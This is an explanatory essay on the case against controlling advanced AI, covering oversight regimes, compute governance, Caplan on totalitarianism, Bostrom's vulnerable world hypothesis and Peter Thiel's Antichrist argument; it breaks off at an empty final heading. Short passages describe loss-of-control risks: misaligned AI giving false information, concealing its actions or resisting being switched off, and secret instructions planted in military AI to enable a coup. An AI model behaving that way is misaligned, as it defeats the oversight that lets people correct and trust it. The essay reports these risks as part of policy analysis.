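# Democracies, authoritarian regimes and the case against controlling advanced AI

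## What is the argument, and what does "controlling AI" mean?

The case against controlling advanced AI is an argument in political theory and technology policy that the power to control AI is itself dangerous. Many researchers and officials fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Some of them propose giving an authority the power to inspect, limit or stop it. Critics reply that somebody could seize or misuse this power, and that the resulting tyranny might be as bad as the catastrophe.

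A person can take this argument seriously and still think AI is dangerous. In 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI development. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that everyone involved thought AI might destroy the world, but they could not agree on whether a pause was possible or would help.

### Operator control and oversight regimes

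People use "controlling AI" to mean two different things. One is operator control, which is the ability of whoever runs an AI system to make it do what they want. Suppose a furniture shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries. The shop has operator control if the chatbot sticks to deliveries and quotes the shop's real charges, and less of it if a customer can talk the chatbot into promising a free sofa.

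An oversight regime is a set of laws, agencies or treaties with power to inspect, license, limit or stop advanced AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies that planes are safe but doesn't build them or run an airline. Joe Carlsmith uses this example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* to argue that a national regulator could tell AI companies to stop or go without controlling any AI itself. The companies would still compete, but each would have to show a neutral body that its next step was safe. "AI control" refers to both operator control and oversight regimes.

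The better operators can control AI, the more it matters who controls the oversight regime. An AI system that doesn't reliably follow instructions is of little use to anyone, including a dictator. Systems that do can do the work of soldiers, police officers and clerks, so a body that decides who may run them, and on what terms, has a say over all that labour. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says successful alignment (getting AI systems to follow someone's intentions) would look like "an army of extremely obedient employees". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, also treats AI that behaves as its operators intend as a possible source of dangerous concentrations of power.

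Control also always belongs to a particular person or group. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that one group can be in control while another group in the same situation has lost it. By this definition, a government whose AI police carry out every order is in control, though the people under those police may not be.

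### Models, compute and open weights

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units. During training, software runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and researchers still understand the inner workings poorly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Here, "advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose models and their successors. A single general-purpose model can write code, answer legal questions and operate a computer.

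Such a model is hard to regulate directly because nobody can yet work out from its weights everything it will do, and tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Most proposals therefore start from compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is physical, expensive and hard to hide. Carlsmith notes that the supply of cutting-edge chips depends on a handful of companies, among them ASML and TSMC, and that data centres draw conspicuous amounts of power. Regulators can also set a numerical limit on compute. The 2023 debaters had in mind a pause in which governments would ban models that took more training compute than, say, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Smaller models would be unrestricted or would be regulated by an agency resembling the US Food and Drug Administration.

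Controlling compute gives a regulator less control over AI as methods improve. Carlsmith starts from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a rival with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half. Faster progress would shorten both times, though a pause might also slow research and lengthen them.

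Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, raise a different difficulty. Researchers and small companies value them because they are cheap to study and adapt. But a developer cannot recall the weights after release, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the model may run on machines that nobody monitors. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. To keep a capability out of circulation, regulators must therefore act before release or find a way to monitor privately owned computers.

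### Kinds of government, capture and lock-in

A democracy is a system in which voters can remove the government, and courts, press and opposition can check it. An authoritarian regime is a government that voters cannot remove and that restricts opposition. Elections alone do not separate the two. The research project V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg, uses a classification of countries into four groups, which Our World in Data (2026) explains in plain terms:

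- In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose the head of the government or the legislature through multi-party elections.
- In an electoral autocracy they can vote in such elections, but they lack freedoms, such as those of expression and association, that would make the vote meaningful.
- In an electoral democracy the elections are free and fair.
- In a liberal democracy citizens also have further individual and minority rights and are equal before the law, and the legislature and courts constrain the executive.

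Both kinds of autocracy are authoritarian regimes. A democracy, as defined above, needs at least some of the checks that distinguish liberal democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in autocracies.

Countries also move between these classes. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, press or rights under an elected government. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years, although they found its elections largely unaffected so far. A government can also use authoritarian methods without being an authoritarian regime. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems are designed, distinguishes authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices,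 which technology can make easier under any type of regime.

A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that tries to control nearly all of social and private life, including families and football clubs that stay out of politics, which many dictators leave alone. In an article on totalitarianism, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people during their four years in power.

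One risk of an oversight regime is capture, in which those who run or influence it use it for their own ends instead of its stated purpose. In the textbook example, an industry captures its regulator, as when established airlines persuade an aviation agency to keep newcomers out. The case against AI control is mostly about a more serious kind, in which a ruler or faction uses the agency against opponents.

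Lock-in means that a political order can no longer be removed from inside or outside. No government has achieved it. According to 80,000 Hours, war, domestic resistance and the ruler's death have eventually brought down or changed totalitarian regimes. Advanced AI might weaken all three threats. It could give one state an overwhelming military lead and find dissidents early, and a ruler might direct an AI system to keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler dies.

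### The argument

With these terms the case against AI control comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Control over advanced AI is great political power.
2. An oversight regime strong enough to prevent disaster concentrates that power.
3. Whoever builds or inherits the regime can turn it to other ends.
4. The resulting tyranny could be as bad as the disaster, or likelier.
5. So nobody should build the regime.

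"Control" in premise 1 means operator control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a strong form of the premise, that almost all power in the world could end up with one country, one company or even one person. One route is military. If AI systems run the army, someone who plants secret instructions in them, or who already holds high office, may be able to carry out a coup without winning over any officers. Another route is economic, with a country or company turning a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance.

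Premise 2 moves from operator control to the oversight regime, and how much power that regime concentrates depends on what "strong enough to prevent disaster" requires. A rule that companies must publish their safety tests would concentrate very little power. But Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a worldwide ban lasting decades would probably take a world government, because any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. Carlsmith worries less about national regulators than about international schemes that put all development into a single project, or that rely on one country's military supremacy for enforcement. In such schemes, the body that decides whether development can continue may well also own the AI.

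The words "or inherits" in premise 3 matter because an agency's founders do not choose their successors. A law can outlast the government that passed it, and a dishonest regulator inherits all the files and powers of an honest predecessor. 80,000 Hours thinks strong international institutions may be necessary, but accepts that totalitarian actors could take them over, as they have taken over democratic countries in the past. Patel similarly objects to a national AI regulator, arguing that a would-be despot could stretch vague terms like "catastrophic risk" to cover almost anything.

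Premise 4 combines a claim about how bad tyranny would be with a claim about how likely it is, and a person may accept either without the other. 80,000 Hours calls permanent totalitarianism "as bad (or even worse) than extinction", but roughly estimates the chance of it over the next century or so at below 1%. Barnett grants that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and would accept the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

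Getting from premise 4 to the conclusion requires comparing changes in risk. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the disaster and the tyranny would be equally bad. An oversight regime that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of tyranny from 1% to 3% is worth having, because it removes six percentage points of one danger and adds two of the other. If it raises the chance of tyranny from 1% to 9%, it does more harm than good. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than tyranny would weight the points differently. The chance of tyranny starts above zero because AI could also concentrate power without an oversight regime.

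### Where democracies and authoritarian regimes come in

The difference between democracies and authoritarian governments matters to premise 3, the claim that whoever holds the oversight regime can turn it to other ends, although none of the premises mentions a form of government. The premise is weaker for a democracy if courts, newspapers and elections reliably stop its government from doing this, but not if AI itself weakens those checks or if democracies often backslide. It also matters whether AI helps authoritarian governments more than it helps democracies, because that affects how much harm an authoritarian government could do if it inherited the oversight regime, and for how long.

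The same comparison supports a rival conclusion. If control over advanced AI is great political power, and authoritarian regimes would abuse it more than democracies would, one might infer that democracies should gain control first and that slowing them down is the real danger. Carlsmith, who favours building the means to restrain AI, concedes that restraint could give authoritarian states an advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes the rival conclusion, arguing that even an American victory in a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be unlikely to preserve liberal democracy.

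### The assumption that somebody can control the AI

People who fear that a tyrant will control advanced AI, or hope that a democracy will control it first, assume that somebody can control it. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. The idea dates from the early days of computing, when Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are in a setting that lets them do so. Systems might have that tendency because they are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with those of their developers, their users or society. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it was doing or resist being switched off. Experts disagree widely about how likely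 loss of control is, and while some consider it implausible, others think it could end in human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a broader definition, which includes people passively handing over control, and cites evidence that present systems sometimes use their limited ability to undermine control.

If building advanced AI is likely to result in loss of control, premise 1 needs qualifying, because a system that nobody can direct is of little political use to its owner. An oversight regime could still be dangerous, since its inspectors would have the power to enter data centres, search computers and forbid research.

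## Does preventing technological catastrophe require a world police state?

In 1946, a few months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, atomic scientists published *One World or None*, a book of essays. Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer contributed, and the first edition sold 100,000 copies. One chapter was titled "There is no defense". If that was right, nations had to put the bomb under international control or face destruction. The United States proposed such control that June in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union refused to endorse. The slogan "one world or none" presents a choice between unity and ruin, but it doesn't describe what life in a united world would be like.

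### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan addressed that omission in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Caplan asked whether this was "inherent or accidental", as he put it in a summary on the economics site Econlib (2005).

Hitler's regime ended in military defeat, but Caplan thinks that a less aggressive Hitler would probably have ruled for life, because he faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and totalitarianism weakened under their successors. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, and three decades later Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union fell apart. In China, Deng Xiaoping turned a totalitarian regime into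 an authoritarian one. Caplan argues that these systems ended because new leaders would not keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the common explanation that the systems had stopped working, since they were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

Caplan argues that those leaders, who had risen through the party, lost faith in it because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, and North Korea has since passed power from father to son twice. But a country that cannot borrow ideas falls behind, and eventually its neighbours could remove the government at little risk to themselves. Ordinary authoritarian regimes hardly face this dilemma, because many of them offer a reasonable standard of living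 and their people can look abroad without becoming badly demoralised.

Caplan thinks new technology could solve the problem of succession. Brain scans could expose secret sceptics inside the party, drugs or genetic selection could make a population docile, and medicine could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He thinks better surveillance would not solve the problem, because the danger to the regime comes from those secret sceptics, and a camera cannot show what an official privately thinks. He concedes that past technology may have had the opposite effect, since photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise.

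A totalitarian world government would have no outside world to undermine it. Its officials would have no freer country to visit, and it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anybody. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, perhaps when regional unions merge or a global environmental agency gains the power to enforce its decisions, but it could later turn totalitarian. He feared that exaggerated warnings of doom would give countries a reason to unite. He also accepted that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

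Caplan then estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to decide about it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
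| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

In Caplan's estimates, the number of countries affects the risk far more than the technology does. Going from many countries to one multiplies the risk by 250, while giving governments genetic screening roughly triples it. The figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance of appearing in that time, because a quarter of 20% already makes up the full 5%. Spread evenly over ten centuries, his 5% is about half a percentage point per century, which is compatible with 80,000 Hours' rough estimate of below 1%.

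An opponent of AI regulation who cites the 25% figure has to show that the regulation would lead to a single world government. A national licensing agency does not reduce the number of countries, and neither does a treaty that its members can leave. Caplan would reply that strong international agencies tend to grow. Even so, 80,000 Hours notes that a lasting regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of such a regime.

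His historical evidence is also thin, since it consists mainly of two countries in which a successor relaxed the system. The chapter discusses AI only in a footnote. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested in a 2006 paper that a country with a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate the others, creating a world government without a vote. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping the breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

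### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the best-known argument for the institutions that Caplan feared. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far by luck, and that a technology cannot be un-invented once it is discovered.

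Bostrom's main example is an alternate history of physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that it took only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, so any capable physics student could destroy a city. In what Bostrom describes as the optimistic version, a government that wanted to prevent this would have to confiscate batteries, ban glass, pay informers and raid homes.

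Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop a determined individual from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

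He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- Type 1: mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual will cause it. The home-made nuclear bomb is an example.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. If a first strike could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, each side would be afraid to wait.
- Type 2b: very many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up, as in a version of global warming several times worse than the real one.
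- Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger, and people who expect it to be beneficial cause a catastrophe by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They got that right, but in 1954 their successors predicted 6 megatons for a test that produced 15.

Bostrom considers several remedies and rejects most of them as general solutions. Halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Making people kinder does little against a Type 1 danger, because one exception may be enough to cause disaster. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The two remaining remedies are preventive policing good enough to stop almost anybody before they act, and global governance strong enough to bind states that want to defect. Some dangers would require both. If a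 single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". The tag has cameras and microphones and uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI systems analyse in real time. When they detect something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station looks at the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

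### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10% chance should therefore give the reason about a tenth of the weight it would have if the hypothesis were certain. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. People who quote the freedom tag, including the investor Peter Thiel, often treat it as a proposal, but Bostrom does not say whether the benefits of such a system would outweigh the harms. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

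Bostrom also concedes most of what Caplan would say. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody else. A world government captured by a pernicious ideology might end political progress by never allowing anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom calls a surveillance system that governments build in advance and leave mostly unused "turnkey totalitarianism". Yet he thinks one might be necessary, because the warning before a Type 1 disaster could be as short as hours or days. He hopes that engineers could limit the danger by requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates, but says it is unclear whether this would work in practice.

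The hypothesis doesn't require the global authority to be democratic or even legitimate. Bostrom notes that, as far as this one argument goes, a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would suffice. This is the best support for premise 2 of the case against AI control, that a regime strong enough to prevent disaster concentrates power, and it comes from a writer who takes the disaster seriously. Bostrom's one answer to Caplan, given in correspondence about the earlier chapter, was that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that a democratic world government, once it exists, has at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian.

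### Objections to the hypothesis

Robin Hanson, an economist who admires Bostrom's work, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, he wrote that many people in technology believed small groups could do more and more damage, for example with germs or computer hacking, but he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at historical estimates of how lethal weapons are and found no strong trend in the harm small actors can do; the heaviest weapons need large support teams.

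This is useful evidence against the claim that things are steadily getting worse, but weak evidence about whether one future discovery might be different. The atomic bomb was a break from the trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so its inhabitants would think fire impossible until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Then one of them could set the planet alight with a little oxygen and a spark, because magnesium, once lit, can keep burning by taking oxygen from the carbon dioxide. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable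 without any sign of it in its history.

Hanson also worried that policy built around unlikely disasters would go wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some unlikely disasters call for more government and others for less, and nobody has a good method for weighing them against each other. Bostrom said almost nothing about the drawbacks of policing and global governance because he thought they were well known. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should also look for unfamiliar harms. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats Bostrom's argument as a complete case, though Bostrom did not present it as one.

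Advocates of rapid technological progress object that the urn model leaves out interactions between inventions, since a dangerous one may have an antidote. Vaccines, masks and better immune systems could all make an engineered virus less deadly. Suppose the urn contains one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black one comes first half the time, but if they draw both together it never comes alone. On this view faster progress is safer. But the argument depends on an antidote working as soon as someone discovers it. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, while the defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and distribute it almost everywhere. The argument also omits part of Bostrom's definition, under which a technology is a black ball only if it devastates civilisation by default, despite ordinary defences.

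The same critics are more persuasive about the police state. A government with the power to prevent a catastrophe might not use it for that. Existing governments subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming, although they have the power to stop. A world government would also want to keep its position. It would probably hold on to nuclear weapons and advanced AI for its own use, and it might suppress harmless inventions, including possible antidotes, because they could strengthen its opponents. The *cosmopolitan case against world government* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere to move to.

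A police state might produce more of the people it was meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the point matters because Bostrom's argument takes the existence of such people more or less for granted. Ćirković would rather reduce their number, and map possible technologies in advance so that people can avoid developing the catastrophic ones.

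Nielsen used to believe that society should pursue science aggressively and restrict only its obviously harmful uses. The hypothesis has made him doubt that this approach can work forever, but he still finds Bostrom's remedy extreme. His alternative is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it will detect catastrophic plans and leave people's other liberties intact. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have served the regime that built them. This encourages him, because it means designers have hardly tried anything better. But he has not produced a design, and he notes that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computation is. Whoever ran even a well-designed system would have few competitors to keep them honest.

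### From kitchen-table weapons to data centres

The argument for watching everybody depends on almost anyone being able to cause the disaster and the materials being everywhere, as in the Type 1 case. Neither is true of training the most capable AI models, which at present takes large data centres full of chips from a handful of manufacturers. In this respect AI resembles the real nuclear bomb more than the imaginary one. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed a crude bomb would be simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium compound. People are protected because that material is hard to make and its distribution is controlled. Inspectors could likewise oversee AI training at data centres without knowing what anyone does at home, provided that there are reliable methods for verifying how compute is used.

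Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible Type 2a danger. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody less careful. The remedy is an enforceable agreement among a few companies and states. Freedom tags would not help, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make conflicts between states worse. So premise 2 applies to AI training in a weaker form. The overseers would have great power over one industry, and over any state that wanted to defy them, but they would not need to watch the general population.

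Trained models are harder to contain than the data centres that produced them. If a developer releases the weights of a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the danger becomes Type 1. Governments can still control access to the DNA that the amateur would need. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines. There is no equivalent supplier to monitor for attacks carried out entirely with software, such as those on computer networks.

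All of this becomes less stable as the compute needed to train a model falls. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 180 in five years and 33,000 in ten. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would then take about 550 in five years and three in ten, even if the chips themselves did not improve. The halving may not continue that long. If it did, a regulator trying to prevent anyone from training that model would have to inspect a few enormous buildings at first, then thousands of ordinary businesses, and eventually people's homes.

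Bostrom recommends discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper enrichment would make bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. Discouraging research is much less attractive in AI, because the work that makes dangerous models cheaper to train also makes useful ones cheaper. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to do it.

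How much intrusion this would eventually require depends on why the model is dangerous. A model that could give one army a decisive advantage this year may be harmless in private hands ten years later, when every army has something better. But some models, such as one that can help someone make a pathogen, are dangerous regardless of who else has one, and controlling data centres only delays that danger. The delay is valuable if people use it to develop defences first, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. If no adequate defence is possible, the regulator has to choose between accepting the risk and watching far more people, and Barnett's claim that a ban lasting decades would require a world government becomes much more plausible.

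Surveillance would get cheaper during the same years. Bostrom's figure of $140 a person depended on falling prices for cameras, data storage and computing, and on AI that can interpret the recordings. A government that could no longer control AI by inspecting data centres might therefore be able to afford to monitor everyone instead.

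## Who opposes AI regulation for fear of tyranny, and how much does that fear count?

Peter Thiel is probably the best-known person to oppose AI regulation on the ground that it could lead to tyranny. He is a billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which analyses data for governments. He thinks fear of catastrophe could persuade people to accept a state that watches everyone. Borrowing from the Bible, he calls a catastrophe such as nuclear war or AI that goes wrong "Armageddon". He calls a world state, or the person who runs it, the "Antichrist", after the false saviour who, in Christian tradition, rules the world shortly before it ends.

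### Thiel's argument

Thiel explained his reasoning in an interview recorded in October 2024 by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He began with two works of fiction from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which an Antichrist takes over the world. Neither author explains very well how he does it. As Thiel tells it, the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember, and then everyone submits. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb provides the missing explanation. After 1945 people could imagine a weapon that would end the world, so a leader could win power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and offering to save them.

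Thiel then turned to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He argued that if preventing catastrophe takes extremely effective global policing, then preventing an AI catastrophe means stopping anyone from programming the AI, and the police would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Hardly anyone would choose to live like that, though people who were scared enough might, and Thiel called their fear "the weapon".

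Thiel opposes a world state partly because he agrees with Lord Acton that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and nothing outside a world state could check it. He also objects that it could tax people as heavily as it liked, because they could not move away, "like East Germany with no escape". His interviewer, Peter Robinson, raised the view of Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule that big government can be good if the smallest possible unit deals with each problem. Thiel replied that this fails for dangers like nuclear weapons, because a city like Palo Alto is not going to decide how to control them.

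Thiel also considers the world state the more neglected danger. He would worry about both dangers, but would be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". He says newspapers discuss nuclear war freely, but anyone who brings up the Antichrist sounds bizarre. He suspects that people play down the danger of a world state because they see it as the solution to all the other dangers.

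That conclusion doesn't follow. One more person may do more good working on a neglected danger, but neglect doesn't make the danger more likely. The risk of a world state was also somewhat less neglected than Thiel suggested. Caplan had estimated the risk numerically in 2008, and the Bostrom paper that Thiel was criticising discusses how a surveillance system could serve a despot.

Regulating AI would require monitoring people's keystrokes only if they could train a dangerous AI at home. Until that is possible, inspectors can monitor data centres instead.

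He made a stronger point only in passing, which is that a world state might not work. People could give up their freedom and find that "somehow the AI still goes mad", leaving them with both tyranny and catastrophe. Supporters of an oversight regime therefore have to show that it would work.

Thiel still accepts some cooperation between countries, such as trade treaties. But he wants people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate them, because he thinks believers won't bother with the details. He also accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but thinks doing without them is even more dangerous. In an economy that has stopped growing, people can gain only at one another's expense, and Thiel expects the politics of such a society to become nastier and more totalitarian. So in his view, a ban on AI could lead to tyranny even without a world state. This part of his argument assumes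 that growth would stop without AI, which he did not try to show in the interview.

### The lectures and the essays

In September 2025 Thiel began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, and somebody leaked them. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize’*, a post in a newsletter hostile to Thiel, notes that Reuters, the Guardian and the Washington Post also obtained transcripts and confirmed they were authentic.

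Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but that in the twenty-first he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", as Gizmodo reported. He now named as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development. He calls such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Fortune (2026). *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a later article in the same magazine, explains that the legionnaires do not know whom they are serving. They campaign for treaties and moratoriums because they are worried about the climate or AI, and a future tyrant takes over what they build. Without the theology, this is premise 3 of the case against AI control, that whoever builds or inherits an oversight regime can turn it to other ends.

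The two essays that Thiel wrote with his friend Sam Wolfe for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal, contain much less about AI. The first, *Voyages to the End of the World* (November 2025), interprets four works of fiction. In one of them, Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the Americans and Soviets set up a world government to protect the planet. Thiel and Wolfe write that this character knows "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future". They prefer the Japanese comic *One Piece* because it shows the results of eight centuries of world government. That government has suppressed old technologies, and it orders the execution of the scientist who tells the world about them. Asked to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon, Thiel and Wolfe answer "Neither" and hope for a third way, which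 they don't describe.

*Watchmen* is an odd guide to AI policy because its alien threat is a hoax. People who give up freedom to escape an invented danger get nothing in return. If the danger is real, they have to weigh it against the loss of freedom.

The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026), argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and mostly kept quiet about it. AI appears once, in a list of things that frighten young people. Lichtenberg describes the essay as a portrait of a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes", but it contains no such figure. Its main suspect is Hans Küng, a theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic. Even so, the first essay was the magazine's second most popular article of 2025, according to Farrow in *Corrupting the Katechon*.

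### The Pope, and China

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI. It called for robust regulation and urged people to "disarm" AI (Fauria, 2026). Thiel attacked it on 30 June at the Aspen Ideas Festival. He said the encyclical might influence American policymakers but Chinese leaders were unlikely to heed it, so it could slow only one side in the race to advance AI. Leo was therefore "working for the Chinese Communists", Thiel said. The audience laughed, according to the National Catholic Reporter. *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Thiel repeated the charge on a podcast in September, adding that he did not mean Leo was an agent of the communists, only that he was acting as a "useful idiot" for them.

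The complaint about the Pope is a different argument from the one about a world state, and it is hard to make both against the same proposal. A world state requires China to live under the same rules as everyone else, while the complaint about the Pope depends on China not doing so. Thiel could say that regulation ends in tyranny if every country complies, and in Chinese dominance if only the West does. But one treaty cannot have both results, so an opponent has to decide which is likely and give evidence for it.

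The evidence about China is mixed. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described the country as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Xi Jinping's attitude with President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". Governments often favour oversight in speeches and resist it in practice, so Thiel may be right. But the Communist Party's disregard for the Pope is weak evidence about whether it would keep a treaty that suited it.

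Pope Leo shares some of Thiel's fear. In his encyclical, he warns that "neither the individual nor the family should be subsumed by the State", a line that the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* quotes as part of an alternative to the Chinese model. In the podcast episode *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026) present the text as opposing centralised power, not technology. People who fear concentrated power can therefore support or oppose regulation, depending on whether they are more afraid of the companies and governments that run AI or of the body that would oversee them.

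### Replies to Thiel

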